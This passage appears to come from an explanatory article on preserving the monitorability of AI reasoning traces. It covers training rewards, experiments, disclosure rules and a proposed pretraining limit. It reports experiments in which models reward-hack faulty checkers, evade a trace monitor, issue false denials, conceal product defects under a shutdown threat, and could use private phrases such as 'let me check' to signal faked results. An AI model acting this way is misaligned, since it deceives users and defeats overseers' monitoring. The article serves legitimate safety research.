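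*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes going further by training a model to stop partway through its layers on tokens that are easy to predict. The model could then do less computation internally and would have to write out more of its reasoning. The group behind the proposal is still looking for collaborators and has no results yet on how this would affect accuracy.

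### Rewarding traces that predict the output

OpenAI's penalty punished models for what their traces revealed. A reward can also favor traces that reveal more. In February 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proposed rewarding a trace for how well it predicts the model's own output. They use a quantity called conditional mutual information:

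I(*O*; *Z* | *X*)

If *X* is the prompt, *Z* the trace and *O* the output, the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt. The paper proves that a trace can help a monitor only if this quantity is above zero. A positive value isn't enough, because the trace might reveal how long a program will be but not whether it cheats.

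To estimate it, they use the group of attempts that the training algorithm already produces for each prompt. Each attempt earns

reward = [ ln P(output | its own trace) − ln (average of P(output | each trace in the group)) ] / length of the output

Suppose a model makes four attempts with one-token outputs, and gives the first output a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three traces. The average is 0.275 and the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.275), or about 1.07. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be 0. Cheating therefore scores well after a trace that openly plans it, while the same cheating scores badly after an innocent trace.

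One experiment used mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. On a problem about melting snowballs, the model reasoned to ½ but answered −50. When it also earned a reward for satisfying a monitor that read its trace, it reasoned to ½ and answered ½. The correct answer was ⅕, so the trace now matched the output, but the reasoning was no better.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, the October paper by Anwar and colleagues, applies this reward in a separate training stage, with no reward for solving the task. It caps the reward so that traces that are already informative can't earn more, which concentrates training on the least informative ones. It also adds a penalty for changing what the model outputs after a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving phrases private meanings, for example by using "let me check" to signal a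 faked result.

They tried this on three models whose traces they had first made worse:

- They trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. A score from 0 to 4, which combines legibility and coverage, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on hard science questions.
- They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its trace.
- They trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. The first documents taught it to conceal product defects from customers, and later ones described a trace monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment.

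With the first model, the new training recovered 56% of the lost score but reduced the token savings by about a fifth. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% and reduced the savings by more than a quarter. The score had dropped only slightly to begin with, so the recovery was small.

The results for the other two are more striking. The last row is calculated from the two above it:

| | Programming model, before and after | Customer-support model, before and after |
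|---|---|---|
| Attempts with cheating or a false denial | 86.3%, 26.6% | 55.6%, 24.5% |
| Share of these the monitor caught | 1.4%, 37.4% | 39.5%, 93.1% |
| Uncaught, per 100 attempts | about 85, 17 | about 34, 2 |

The penalty on changed meanings also had a drawback. Without it, the programming model cheated in only 10.7% of attempts, and the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating. But the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the honest attempts, compared with 3.9% with the penalty, and far fewer programs worked.

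The method also helped models with undamaged traces. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting unsafe responses from a partial trace rose from 64% to 75%, counting safe and unsafe cases equally. The accuracy of a probe that read the model's activations rose from 71% to 80%. The main drawback is that the traces get longer. On the science questions, those of the undamaged GPT-OSS-120B grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115 in the less restricted version of the training.

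### Does this avoid the objection to training on traces?

This method partly avoids the problem with OpenAI's penalty, which taught a model to satisfy a particular monitor. No monitor takes part in the training here, and hiding a cheat lowers the reward instead of protecting it. After accounting for length, Anwar and colleagues also found no meaningful increase in the model's control over its reasoning trace on the science questions.

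But the formula uses the model itself as the reader, so a phrase that only the model can interpret scores as well as plain English. The penalty discourages only new private meanings, so a model that already had a private vocabulary could keep using it.

The reward also depends only on how well the trace predicts the output. In Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis task, a trace containing an argument for a diagnosis already makes that diagnosis predictable. Mentioning that the patient's sex influenced the argument would not make it more predictable, so it would add little or no reward.

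Training directly on traces also weakens the case for trusting them, even when the training favors openness. Much of that case is that nobody trains traces to look a certain way, which makes them a test the model hasn't practiced for. In the programming experiment, most of the improvement came from the model moving to traces that already led to correct code. That is good for users, but if the model still has some inclination to cheat, the developer will see fewer signs of it.

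Nobody has yet shown that the improvement lasts through further training or deliberate pressure to evade monitors, or that it carries over to stronger agents that misbehave without being trained to. The method looks promising for repairing damage from length penalties, but it would be premature to use it on a frontier model and treat that as proof that the model's traces are trustworthy.

### Rules and disclosure

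Korbak and colleagues' 2025 position paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when making decisions about training and deployment. The Frontier Model Forum adopted similar norms in January 2026. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible. But the norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal", and the Forum's brief says other considerations may override them. The brief gives no figure for how much capability a developer should give up.

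Davies and Bearman propose that developers report five things: whether qualified outsiders can read the raw traces and check the architecture, how legible the traces are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behavior escapes the monitor, and how much reading the traces improves on monitoring actions alone. They judged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind fully report only the last of these. Disclosure is less of a burden than longer traces, but it carries risks. Rivals can use raw traces to train their own models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman would limit access to vetted evaluators. METR has already read internal models' raw traces on such terms.

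They don't prescribe which tests to use, partly so that developers can't train for a particular one. This makes the tests harder to game, but it also means that nobody can compare the companies' results, which is still a problem they themselves complain about.

Redwood Research wants companies to report on internal prototypes as well as released models, disclosing the serial depth of any model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier. An outside group could verify the figures without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Each company would also publish how it trades performance against monitorability. Redwood concedes that this would reveal some intellectual property.

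*The case for reasoning transparency*, a September 2026 essay by Shah and Dragan of Google DeepMind, calls for better measurement, closer scrutiny of training practices, and commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures, according to Davies and Bearman's summary. A developer that wanted to move away from written reasoning would first have to show that its new design was no harder to monitor. Today the burden of proof falls on outsiders, who have to show that a new design is harder to monitor, usually without access to it.

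According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the reporting requested in the 2025 position paper into a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. Developers choose whether to sign the code. A filing gives the regulator information it can act on, but does not by itself set a minimum level of monitorability.

### Why one developer may not pay alone

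*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes the situation as a collective action problem. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two developers. A developer that keeps its traces readable loses 10 units but lowers a risk they share by an amount worth 6 units to each of them.

| | The rival keeps traces readable | The rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps traces readable | 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
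| The developer doesn't | 6 | 0 |

Both are better off if both pay than if neither does. But whatever the rival does, each developer gains 4 units by not paying.

Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would help by assuring each developer that the others are also keeping their models' reasoning readable. In this example, that assurance wouldn't change a developer's decision, because it still does better by stopping even when it knows its rival is continuing. Disclosure would have to come with a penalty for stopping, such as lost customers or a fine. Davies and Bearman acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra despite the scrutiny its own disclosure attracted, so reputational damage may not be a large enough penalty.

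The example also leaves out what a developer gains from its own monitoring. Readable traces help a company find faulty rewards and stop its agents before they break into someone else's systems. If that is worth another 5 units, keeping the reasoning readable is the better choice whatever the rival does. The dispute over common rules is partly about how large this private benefit is, and nobody has published an estimate.

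Developers don't all seem to be losing readability in the same way. Google DeepMind says its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, is harder to monitor than its past models, but that its traces are still legible and it has no more control over them than Gemini 3.1 Pro had over traces of equal length. If this is right, a developer can reach the frontier without the jump in control that OpenAI found in Astra. But Google DeepMind made the measurement itself, and we don't know what, if anything, it gave up to get this result.

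### A limit on pretraining

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a much more drastic measure. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *An Alien Mind* that Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that the situation called for broader intervention. Pachocki's November essay for OpenAI describes one form this could take, in which developers would agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to trace monitoring.

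Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, and further damage to current ways of auditing models, at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't name the limit. OpenAI's model that began solving open mathematics problems is at about 0.76. Moving from there to the lower range would raise the typical probability a model gives the right token from 47% to only about 50%, so a small measurement error could change whether a model is judged to be past the limit.

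He prefers this metric because it applies no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves. He thinks AI systems could produce many advances in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for alignment and monitoring to keep up.

The limit would restrict what is probably the main source of Astra's ability to reason silently. Developers would remain free to lengthen traces, because written reasoning doesn't lower log-perplexity. That makes log-perplexity a weaker measure of capability, but a limit based on it would steer developers toward more readable reasoning. The limit would still miss some hidden reasoning. For example, Deng and colleagues taught a small model to multiply silently through specialized training that need not improve its predictions of ordinary code.

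Comparing companies is also hard because they use different test data and train on different data mixtures, as Pachocki acknowledges. The developer with the best pretraining would lose the most by agreeing, because it would have to stop first while the others caught up.

### Whether to preserve the trace or replace it

The argument against spending much to keep reasoning readable is that monitoring traces will become less effective anyway. Better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, and no rule about grading traces or model depth prevents this. The Frontier Model Forum expects that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions. Money spent on longer traces could instead go to monitors that read activations, which developers will eventually need. Keeping reasoning that only looks readable could even do harm if people go on trusting it.

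Supporters of common limits can accept the forecast and still want the delay that limits would bring. A commenter on *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in activations) argues that an agreement on architecture would give interpretability research more time. The commenter would combine that agreement with monitorability scores in one commitment, and warns against relying on the scores alone because they can make a model look safer than it is.

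The two kinds of work also compete less than the argument assumes. Anwar and colleagues' training improved the activation probe along with the trace monitors. Researchers can also check new tools against a readable trace. If a probe indicates that a model is planning to cheat, they can look at what the model wrote.

The reply is that delay helps only if people use the time. A limit with no end date and no definition of success could last indefinitely, or end as soon as a developer under commercial pressure declared its new monitor good enough. Pachocki asks for a concrete milestone but does not propose a test for it. Davies and Bearman's comparison of monitors with and without the trace could be adapted into one. A new method would pass if it caught as much misbehavior from activations as a good monitor once caught from text, including kinds its makers hadn't trained it to find.
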